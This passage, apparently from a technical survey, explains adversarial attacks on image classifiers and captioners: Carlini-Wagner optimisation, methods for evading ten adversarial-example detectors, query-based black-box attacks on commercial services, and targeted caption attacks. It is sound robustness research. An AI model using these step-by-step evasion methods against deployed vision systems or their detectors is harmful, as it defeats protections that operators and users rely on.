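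Using logits matters even without a defence. In a test on MNIST with random targets, attacks using the margin between logits always succeeded, while those using the margin between probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Probabilities change very little near the original image but very fast near the boundary. For one probability-based loss, the gradient was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, and the attack overshoots. Logits change almost linearly, so one value of c works throughout. Cross-entropy, which earlier attacks used, always succeeded in this test but needed changes about 25% larger.

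**The change of variables.** Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but many good optimisers cannot handle such limits. Clipping after each step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Putting the clipping inside the loss creates flat regions where the gradient is zero. The attack avoids both problems by searching over a new variable w, with one entry for each pixel value:

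x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid picture. An entry of 0 in w gives a pixel value of 0.5, 2 gives about 0.98, and −2 gives about 0.02. The attacker can therefore use an ordinary optimiser. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam because it was the fastest of the three they tried.

The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that changes the label. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label stays the same, while too large a c moves the image further than necessary. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 optimisation steps. For 70% of images, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and for 98% it was within 30%.

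The attack can also start from several random points near the image, for the same reason PGD does. Finally, it rounds every pixel value to one of the 256 levels that image files use, and repairs the result if rounding undoes the attack. All this made it 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but no image took more than a few minutes.

The ℓ∞ version needs a different distance term because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent would shrink the largest change while another grew past it, then alternate between the two. The attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes are below it. A third version minimises the number of altered pixels. It runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack fails.

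### Distilled and ordinary networks compared

All three versions reached the chosen label on every image, whether or not the network was distilled. The table gives the average change needed for a random target.

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels altered | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
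| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is clearly right on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, distillation made a real difference, nearly doubling the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances the attacks needed, but even the larger ℓ∞ distance is well inside the usual budget of 0.031. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had made the older attack fail more and more often, but it had no visible effect on the distance the new ℓ2 attack needed (the correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05).

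On ordinary networks, the new attack's advantage depended on the norm. Iterative gradient sign was almost as good in ℓ∞, where it succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 with an average change of 0.014. The one-step method reached a random target only 51% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The new ℓ∞ attack always succeeded against Inception v3, with an average change of 0.006, or about one and a half steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

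In a second test, Carlini and Wagner attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, raising κ so that it misclassified them with high confidence. At κ = 40, practically all of these examples also fooled the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner recommended this transfer test for any new defence, because it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

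Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could now evade their defence. They attributed this partly to gradient masking, because the defence had destroyed the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a modified version to address the problem.

### Ten detectors

Nobody had managed to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, so several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data using the directions in which it varies most. Two applied other statistical tests, and the last two checked or changed the prediction by adding randomness or blurring the image.

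Some detectors failed against an attacker who didn't know they were in use. One took its input from the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best trained version caught 81% and also rejected 28% of clean images. A statistical test that compares whole batches of images could not distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones.

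Another detector worked on MNIST because the border of the picture is almost always black. It relied on adversarial digits giving unusual weight to the last principal components, which mostly describe that border. Ordinary attacks had put faint noise there, so an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, so it was not the basic property of adversarial examples it had seemed to be.

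For an attacker who knows the detector, Carlini and Wagner changed the loss to include it. When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into one function with an extra class, "adversarial". The logit of this class was

(detector's logit + 1) × largest logit of the classifier.

If the largest ordinary logit is 3, a detector logit of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 4.5, which makes it the predicted class. A detector logit of −0.5 gives the extra class only 1.5, so the prediction is an ordinary class. An attack that makes the combined function predict a wrong ordinary label therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector at once. The formula also keeps the function close to linear, so a single value of c still works.

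Other detectors required different changes to the attack. Kernel density estimation compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that carry the predicted label. To evade it, the attack added a penalty that fell to zero once the altered image looked more typical than half the training set. Blurring was the easiest to defeat because averaging each 3×3 block of pixels is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, and the attacker can compute gradients through that layer.

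The hardest detector to evade used dropout, which randomly switches off units. It ran the network 30 times and rejected the image if the predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-class method, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They traced the failure to their loss, which again relied on probabilities. They then sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network and attacked the average of the logit-margin losses across those versions. This succeeded 98% of the time.

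| Detector | Dataset | Average ℓ2 change without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density estimation | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, attacks could evade kernel density estimation or dropout only by making changes that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, kernel density estimation was useless, because 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the originals. Only dropout still made a large difference there, and Carlini and Wagner called it the one defence that they had not completely broken. The altered images still looked unchanged to a person, but the changes had an ℓ2 size of 1.1, more than twice the budget of 0.5 that later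 became usual. A test at that budget would probably have shown dropout to have some robustness to targeted attacks.

### The lesson in 2017

The argument for distillation had assumed that existing attacks were close to optimal on any model, which was hard to maintain after these results. Carlini and Wagner advised people testing their own defences to use strong iterative attacks and design a loss for the particular defence. They also recommended reporting how many clean images a detector rejects, testing on more than MNIST, and publishing code, which was unavailable for seven of the ten detectors. In their 2016 note on distillation, they had already asked defenders to find out why an attack fails before taking the failure as evidence of robustness. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped at their first attack on the dropout detector, it would have looked far stronger than it was.

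Researchers disagreed about how hopeful to be about defences. Carlini and Wagner knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction. Mądry and colleagues wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" if training used a strong enough attack. They published their networks and invited others to break them.

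## 2016 to 2025: attacks without the model's gradients

PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and calculating it exactly requires the model's weights. Companies that sell image recognition over the internet keep those weights private. An attacker can still upload images and receive outputs, which may be a probability for every class or just a label. Sometimes the attacker cannot test images on the target model at all.

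The method depends on which of the target model's outputs the attacker can see. An attacker who sees none makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model and relies on them to transfer to the target. One who sees probabilities can estimate the gradient or search for adversarial examples without it. One who sees only labels can still train a surrogate or trace the target's decision boundary.

### Training a copy of the target

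Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built surrogates from labels alone. The attacker collects about 100 images, asks the target to label them, and trains a small model on the answers. That is too little data, and random noise turned out to be useless as extra training data. The attacker therefore makes a new image from each old one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x)).

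Here F_y is the surrogate's output for the label y that the target gave, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The new images are shifted in directions that change the surrogate's output quickly, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundaries. The attacker has the target label them, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

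The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks on customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got back a network of unknown design that was 94.97% accurate. Their surrogate, started from 150 other MNIST digits, was only 81.20% accurate. But when they used the surrogate to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method, at ε = 0.3, the MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% of them. Another surrogate, started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67% accurate, and the MetaMind network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

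Digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google were no more robust. With 800 queries to each and a logistic regression as the surrogate, the attack made them misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of its adversarial images, respectively.

These were weak targets, however, because the researchers had trained all three models themselves through the companies' tools, and Amazon's was a logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to fool. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the Google service in this test, which learns from the customer's data, from Google's Cloud Vision, which the company trained on large amounts of its own data. The attack was also allowed to make large changes to the images. An ε of 0.3 is common on MNIST but nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for small colour pictures. At 0.3, the attack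 fooled a traffic-sign network 64% to 69% of the time.

Adversarial examples made with a surrogate also fooled defensively distilled models at every temperature that Papernot and colleagues tried, probably because the surrogate is not distilled, so its gradient does not vanish.

### Choosing the label, and attacking several surrogates at once

An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, but it rarely makes the other model give the label the attacker chose. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted examples made on one network fooled a different network 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples always produced the chosen label on the network they were made for, but did so at most 4% of the time on the others.

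Liu and colleagues looked for a geometric reason by mapping the labels that each network gave across a plane around one photograph. The region with the correct label had nearly the same edges in all five networks, so a change that moved the image out of this region in one network tended to do so in the others. Farther out, their labels differed. Across the whole plane, each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. This may also explain why a one-step attack, which searches along a single line, rarely finds the label an attacker has chosen.

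They reasoned that an image which fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. Given k surrogates, they solved

minimise −log(α₁p₁(x′) + … + αₖpₖ(x′)) + λ · d(x, x′).

Here pᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives the target label, the weights αᵢ sum to 1, and d is the distance from the original image. In the experiments the weights were equal and λ was zero, so only the optimiser's step size and its 100 iterations limited how much the image changed. Liu and colleagues held out each network in turn and attacked the other four together.

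| Held-out network | Chosen label, one surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates | Any error, one surrogate | Any error, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 61–81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 62–87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 66–83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 79–81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 82–95% | 95% |

The targeted images made on four surrogates had a root-mean-square change of about 30 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 23 for one surrogate. That difference probably doesn't explain the improvement, because larger changes did not help the single-surrogate attack. All of these changes are big compared with the usual ImageNet budget today, which allows no pixel value to change by more than 4.

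The objective's weakness is that it averages probabilities. If two surrogates give the target label probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the average is 0.5, the same as if both gave 0.5. The attack can therefore lower its loss by pushing the target's probability close to 1 on one surrogate while leaving it low on the other. Liu and colleagues did find that some of their images failed on networks in the ensemble. Later attacks often average the logits instead.

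They also tried Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. By their own judgement, Clarifai returned a label close to the target for 18% of the images made on four surrogates and 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. For one picture of rosehips, with "stupa" (a Buddhist shrine) as the target, it returned "Buddha, gold, temple". Ensembles of surrogates later became a standard way to attack commercial vision-language models.

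Other researchers tried to stop the attack from fitting its surrogate too closely. One method adds momentum, so that each step also follows the directions of earlier steps. Another randomly resizes and pads the picture before each gradient calculation. A third, from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019), blurs the gradient, which makes the attack less sensitive to small shifts of the picture. How often these attacks transfer depends heavily on the pair of models. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), transfer rates can range from a few percent to almost 100%.

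### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure its slopes directly. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack this way. That attack needs logits, which a service normally doesn't return, but the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For the earlier probabilities of 84.4% for "dog" and 11.4% for "cat", ln(0.844/0.114) is about 2, which matches the logit difference of 3 − 1. The attacker can therefore calculate the logit margin if the service reports enough decimal places.

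To find how the attack's loss f changes with one input value, the attacker moves that value slightly up, then slightly down, and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

Here eᵢ is a change to value i alone, and h is 0.0001. Each slope takes two queries. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 40 steps of PGD would take about 12 million. Inception v3 uses larger pictures, so each gradient takes 536,406 queries.

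Chen and colleagues never computed a full gradient. They measured the slopes for 128 randomly chosen values at a time, then updated those values. On ImageNet they also searched for a coarse 32×32 pattern of changes, with only 3,072 values, and enlarged it to cover the picture. For difficult images they made the pattern finer as the attack went on and concentrated on the areas they had already changed most.

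On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack. It produced the attacker's chosen label in 98.9% of attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, with an average ℓ2 change within about 5% of the white-box figure. Carlini-Wagner examples made on a surrogate model succeeded only 26.74% and 5.3% of the time, respectively. ZOO attacks the target model directly, so its examples don't have to transfer from a surrogate.

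ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images, with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's. Chen and colleagues allowed 192,000 slope measurements per image, or 384,000 queries, which took about 20 minutes. The coarse pattern has only 3,072 values, so the attack measured each one about 62 times on average. Chen and colleagues instead compare the 192,000 measurements with the number of values in the full picture, which is larger.

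Targeted attacks could take far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to get it classified as a "grand piano", a label with an initial probability of 0.0006%. The first success came after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. They could run these on their own graphics card, but a commercial service might charge for every query or notice the traffic. The method also needs very fine control of the input. It relies on changes of 0.0001, about a fortieth of one step on the scale that image files use, so an ordinary 8-bit file would round them away.

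### Random directions and random squares

A cheaper estimate changes every value at once. The attacker draws a random pattern u, measures the slope of the loss along it, and multiplies the pattern by that slope. Averaging n such results gives an estimate of the gradient:

g ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ uⱼ · (f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)) / 2σ,

where each entry of uⱼ comes from a standard normal distribution and σ is a small number.

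With 50 patterns, or 100 queries, this estimate is very poor. If the true gradient is equally strong at all 150,528 values, the estimate has the right sign for only about 50.7% of them. But an attack with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs and moves every value in each step, so about 2,200 more values move the right way than the wrong way. An attacker who uses the same 100 queries to test values one at a time can move only 50 of them the right way. With the queries needed for one full gradient, the attacker can take about 3,000 of these rough steps, making a new estimate at each new position.

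Ilyas and colleagues used random directions to attack ImageNet classifiers. They succeeded more than 99% of the time when they could see all of a classifier's scores, and 94% when they could see only some. The attack takes many more queries than a transfer attack, but is much more likely to work on a given image.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does without slopes altogether. The attack starts by shifting every value of the picture up or down by the full ε, in vertical stripes. It then repeats three steps:

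1. Pick a square at a random position in the picture.
2. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original.
3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it brings the picture closer to a wrong label.

The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on. Each proposal takes one query. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report in *RobustBlack*, a comparison of black-box attacks, that on ImageNet this attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods. A defence that makes gradients useless does not directly affect the search, which is one reason AutoAttack includes this attack.

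### When the target returns only a label

Score-based attacks stop working if the service returns only a label. Small changes to the original picture almost never alter the label, so the attacker can't use them to estimate the gradient.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the original, and gradually moves it closer to the original. The starting image can be random noise or, for a targeted attack, an ordinary photograph of the target class. Each round takes a small random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then a small step straight towards the original. If the model still gives the wrong label, the attacker keeps the new image. If not, the attacker discards it and tries another random step. The image moves along the decision boundary as it becomes more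 like the original.

Most of those random steps reveal very little. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, uses labels to estimate which way the boundary faces:

1. Search along the line between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image sits almost exactly on the boundary. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
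2. Add many small random patterns to this image, one at a time. Count a pattern as +1 if the model gives the wrong label and −1 if it gives the right one.
3. Multiply each pattern by its +1 or −1 and average the results. The average points roughly straight away from the boundary, into the region with the wrong label.
4. Step in that direction, then return to step 1.

A label carries much less information than a score, but at a point on the boundary, if the boundary is flat nearby, 100 labels estimate its direction about as accurately as 100 scores estimate the gradient in the calculation above. Away from the boundary, all the labels are the same and their average is meaningless, so the attack has to keep returning to the boundary.

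Both attacks keep reducing the distance to the original image as the attacker makes more queries, so their success rates depend on the query limit as well as on ε. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, finds that earlier label-only attacks either perform inconsistently across networks or take a long time to run.

### Testing the attacks on robust models

Most of the success rates so far are for models with no defence. Papernot and colleagues found an early hint in 2016 that defended models would be harder to attack. They trained MNIST networks on one-step adversarial examples and attacked them with ε = 0.3. When they trained with ε = 0.15, the surrogate attack succeeded 38.54% of the time, while the one-step attack using the network's own gradient succeeded 10.12% of the time. That gradient was misleading, as in the one-step training that Tramèr and colleagues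 retested. When they trained with the full 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

Other results suggested that defences gave little protection. In 2019, Dong and colleagues crafted images to fool four surrogate models at once, and these images also fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. Dong and colleagues concluded that the defences of the time were "far from real security".

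Djilani and colleagues tested newer attacks on stronger defences with a smaller budget. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 5,000 ImageNet images, at ε = 4/255. All the attacks were untargeted.

| Attack | What it uses | Success, ordinary | Success, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | One surrogate | 57.77% | 1.53% |
| LGV | Many versions of one surrogate | 90.11% | 1.33% |
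| BASES | Ten surrogates and queries | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| TREMBA | Four surrogates and queries | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| SignFlip | Labels, up to 1,000 queries | 40% or less | 4.29% |
| Square Attack | Scores, up to 1,000 queries | Over 40% | 16.05% |

LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and saves its weights along the way. BASES adjusts the ensemble weights αᵢ based on the target's responses. TREMBA trains a network on the surrogates to generate perturbations, then queries the target to search among the perturbations the network can produce.

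The adversarially trained network was an ordinary one from 2020, and much stronger ones existed by the end of the comparison. Yet LGV, which fooled the undefended network nine times out of ten, almost always failed against the trained one. More computation made little difference. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES and TREMBA four times as much, the attacks still succeeded only 2.56% and 5.24% of the time. A larger perturbation budget helped more, but at 16/255 LGV still succeeded only 15.16% of the time on the trained network, compared with 99.66% on the undefended one. A high success rate on undefended models is therefore a poor predictor of how an attack will do against a model with even basic adversarial training.

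With access to the weights, AutoAttack fooled the trained network 43.84% of the time at 4/255. The black-box attacks missed most of these adversarial examples, so their low success rates do not show that the network is safe. Square Attack was also limited to 1,000 queries, while ZOO used 384,000 per image. Djilani and colleagues argue that adversarial training can be a highly effective baseline for systems that people reach only through an online service. That is reasonable for the attacks they ran, but an attacker with more queries might do considerably better.

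Part of the problem was the choice of surrogate, because attacks made on an undefended surrogate exploit weaknesses that adversarial training removes. When Djilani and colleagues switched to robust surrogates, BASES's success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against Swin-L, one of the most robust models available, but fell from 81.08% to 17.94% against the ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence may have to try both kinds of surrogate.

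The surrogates also affected which defence looked best. Of nine defended models, AutoAttack had its lowest success rate, 25.48%, against a model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. BASES with undefended surrogates had a higher success rate against this model than against any of the other eight, though only 4.77%. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because the surrogates resemble the model's ordinary network.

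## 2017 to 2021: making an image captioner say chosen words

An attacker targeting a classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. A captioner writes a sentence, so the attacker can choose either the whole false caption or just a few words that it must contain. In 2017, researchers adapted the optimisation attacks they had developed for classifiers and achieved both with barely visible changes to the image.

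### How a captioner writes a sentence

Most captioners of this period joined two networks. The encoder, a convolutional network usually trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turned the picture into a list of numbers called features. The decoder, a recurrent network, produced the caption one word at a time and updated a memory after each word.

The usual target was Show-and-Tell, which Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues describe in *Show and Tell* (2016). Its decoder receives the picture's features once, before the first word. It then takes a start symbol and computes a logit and a probability for every word in its vocabulary, as a classifier does for every class. The word it picks becomes its next input, and the process repeats until it picks a stop symbol. If S₁ is the start symbol and S_N the stop symbol, the probability of a whole caption S for a picture x is given by

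log P(S | x) = log P(S₂ | x, S₁) + log P(S₃ | x, S₁, S₂) + … + log P(S_N | x, S₁, …, S_N₋₁).

The most probable first word doesn't always begin the most probable sentence. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used beam search, which keeps the 20 best unfinished sentences at each step and extends each one.

A second captioner, from *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), keeps separate features for different parts of the picture. Before choosing each word, it gives every part a weight and feeds the weighted average of the features to the decoder. The picture therefore affects every word directly, while in Show-and-Tell it affects later words only through the decoder's memory.

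### Why a caption is harder to target than a label

An attacker can't simply treat each caption as a class and reuse a classifier attack. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word strings. Nearly all are nonsense, and a captioner could never be made to write most of the rest, because it has learned only the kinds of sentence in its training data.

Synonyms make it hard to define success for an untargeted attack. Two of Show-and-Tell's three best captions for one photograph describe a red stop sign "on the side of a road" and "on the side of a street". Swapping one for the other would change the caption without making it wrong. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, tried a few untargeted attacks and got ungrammatical captions. They thought it made no sense to count the captions such an attack changes.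 Most early work was therefore on targeted attacks.

Those have the opposite problem, because demanding the exact target sentence rejects good paraphrases. Some researchers instead use METEOR, which scores the match between two sentences from 0 to 1 and gives credit for synonyms. Common thresholds for a match are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, which are lenient. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the caption "a dog that is laying down on ground" scores above 0.15 against the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground".

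Each word also depends on the ones before it. If the target begins "A dog" and the captioner writes "A cat", it predicts every later word as part of a sentence about a cat. One wrong word can therefore ruin the rest of the caption, even if the attack had made the later target words likely to follow "A dog".

The first attack on a captioning model avoided some of these difficulties. In September 2017, Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, attacked DenseCap, which finds regions in a picture and writes a short phrase for each. They optimised the picture so that every region would get the same target phrase, without trying to change the regions themselves. DenseCap still found the plates in one photograph, but labelled them all "a window on a building". In a test with 1,000 pictures and five target phrases, at least one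 of DenseCap's five most confident phrases matched the target in 4,983 of 5,000 cases, counting any METEOR score above 0.15 as a match. The most confident phrase matched the target exactly more than half the time for three of the five targets.

### Show-and-Fool: asking for an exact caption

Three months later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, published Show-and-Fool, an attack on captioners that describe the whole picture. Four of the five had also worked on ZOO, the attack that measures gradients through queries, but Show-and-Fool is a white-box attack. It solves

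minimise c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂², with every value of x + δ between −1 and 1.

This is the Carlini-Wagner objective with a new loss. The attack uses the same change of variables to keep pixel values between −1 and 1, the input range of Show-and-Tell's encoder, Inception v3.

For an exact caption, the obvious loss is −log P(S | x + δ), the sum of one term per word. Chen and colleagues also proposed a version that uses logit margins. Let z_t(k) be the logit of word k at position t. The loss is the sum, over the words S_t of the target, of

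max(−κ, largest z_t(k) among the other words − z_t(S_t)).

This is the Carlini-Wagner logit margin for each word, and the limit κ now also keeps the optimiser from concentrating on words that already lead by enough. Suppose one target word leads by 4 and another trails by 2. Without the limit, the optimiser could lower the sum by increasing the first word's lead. With κ = 1, the first word's term stays at −1 and has no gradient, so the optimiser works only on the second word.

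The logits at each position depend on the earlier words, so the attack computes them by feeding the decoder the target caption's own earlier words, regardless of what the captioner would have written. If every target word has the highest logit when the words before it are correct, a captioner that always picks the top word will write the whole target. Beam search could still choose another sentence, so the attack runs the captioner on the altered image to check.

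The attack runs 1,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each value of c. It starts with c = 1, multiplies c by ten until it succeeds, then searches for a smaller value that still works. It runs five rounds in all, and each took about 38 seconds per picture.

### Asking for keywords

An attacker may only want certain words to appear, in any order and with any words around them. For M keywords K₁, …, K_M, the loss is

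Σⱼ min over t of max(−κ, largest z_t(k) among the other words − z_t(Kⱼ)).

The minimum selects the position where keyword Kⱼ is closest to being the top-scoring word, so the attack works only on that position. The position can shift as the picture changes.

There is now no target sentence to feed the decoder, yet it needs earlier words to compute later logits. Chen and colleagues used the captioner's own output and kept it up to date:

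1. Caption the unaltered picture, and use that caption as the decoder's input.
2. Take five optimisation steps on the keyword loss.
3. Caption the altered picture, and use the new caption as the input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the keywords appear or the steps run out.

The caption changes gradually as keywords appear in it. The captioner first described one photograph as "A cake that is sitting on a table". When the attack targeted the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the final caption was "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

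Two keywords can compete for the same position. Suppose that at position 2, after "A", "dog" has a logit of 6.0, "cat" has 5.8, and all other words are lower. The margin for "dog" is 5.8 − 6.0 = −0.2, and the margin for "cat" is 6.0 − 5.8 = 0.2. Both are close to zero, as they would be if the attack had nearly succeeded, but only "dog" can appear there. As long as the gap between the two logits stays below κ, the margins add up to zero however the logits move, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow.

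Chen and colleagues added a gate to prevent this. If one keyword is the top word at a position, the gate replaces the margin of every other keyword there with a very large number. In the example, the margin for "dog" at position 2 stays at −0.2, but the margin for "cat" there becomes very large. If the next-smallest margin for "cat" is at position 5, where it trails the top word by 1.0, that becomes its minimum. The loss rises from 0 to 0.8, and the optimiser can lower it again by raising the score of "cat" at position 5, which could lead to a caption such as "A dog and a cat".

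### Results on Show-and-Tell

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen MSCOCO validation images. They took each target from the caption of another random image, and chose only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as keywords. An exact-caption attack succeeded only if every word matched the target, and a keyword attack only if all the keywords appeared. The distances are averages over the successful attacks.

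| Goal | Success, logit margins | ℓ2 change | Success, log-probabilities | ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

These changes are tiny. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299×299 pixels, or 268,203 values. An ℓ2 change of 2.213, spread evenly, is 2.213/√268,203, or about 0.0043 per value. The range from −1 to 1 covers 255 grey levels, so this is 0.0043 × 127.5, or about 0.54 of a level. *Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019) reran the attack with 1,000 targets and a single starting picture. The attack had a success rate of 95.1% and a signal-to-noise ratio that corresponds to about 0.6 of a level. As with the panda, saving the picture as an ordinary image file could undo the attack.

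The logit margins brought no clear benefit here, since log-probabilities worked about as often and needed smaller changes in every row of the table. Chen and colleagues still recommend logits for testing captioners in general, because a defence like distillation could make the gradient of the probabilities vanish, though the captioner they attacked had no such defence.

Making the captioner say three keywords took a larger change to the image than making it produce a full caption. This is odd, because any image that produces a caption also produces the keywords in it, so the smallest change for the keywords can't be larger than the smallest change for the caption. The two tests may have used different targets, but more likely the keyword attack often fails to find the smallest change.

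When the attack failed to place all three keywords, 72.4% of the captions at c = 1 still contained at least one. At c = 10,000 all of these failed captions did, with an average of 1.59 keywords, but the average ℓ2 change had grown to 29.37, or about seven grey levels per pixel value. When the attack aimed for an exact caption and failed, the result still shared many words with the target.

### Why fooling the encoder's classifier isn't enough

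Since Show-and-Tell's encoder began as a classifier, an attacker might try to make that classifier label a picture "dog" and hope that the caption mentions a dog. Chen and colleagues tested this with 800 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 labelled correctly. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and iterative gradient sign, which both produced the chosen label every time, and then gave the altered pictures to Show-and-Tell.

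Captions matched the false label in only 22.4% of cases for Carlini-Wagner and 34.5% for iterative gradient sign, even though a caption for a picture labelled "broccoli" counted as a success if it mentioned vegetables or just food. The iterative attack also changed the pictures about seven times as much as Show-and-Fool did, in ℓ2 distance.

At least part of the gap between captioners and classifiers has a simpler explanation than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that captioners are inherently harder to attack. The decoder reads the encoder's last hidden layer, not the class logits, so an image can cross a class boundary without its features coming to resemble those of the new class. Show-and-Tell's training had also adjusted the encoder's weights, so the attacks were aimed at a slightly different network from the one the captioner used. With the right loss, the captioner was about as easy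 to fool as an undefended classifier.

### Transfer to other captioners

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues crafted adversarial images against Show-and-Tell and ran them through Show-Attend-and-Tell. Both captioners used Inception v3, but with separately fine-tuned weights. The team compared Show-Attend-and-Tell's caption for each adversarial image with its caption for the clean image and with the attacker's target.

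| κ | c | ℓ2 change | METEOR, clean caption | METEOR, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.268 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.474 | 0.118 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10.952 | 0.110 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.778 | 0.110 | 0.232 |

With the weakest setting, the second captioner's sentences stayed closer to the correct captions than to the target captions. Stronger settings reversed this, but needed changes to the image several times larger than those that fooled Show-and-Tell. Raising κ from 5 to 10 doubled the change, to about 5.4 grey levels per value, with almost no improvement in the results.

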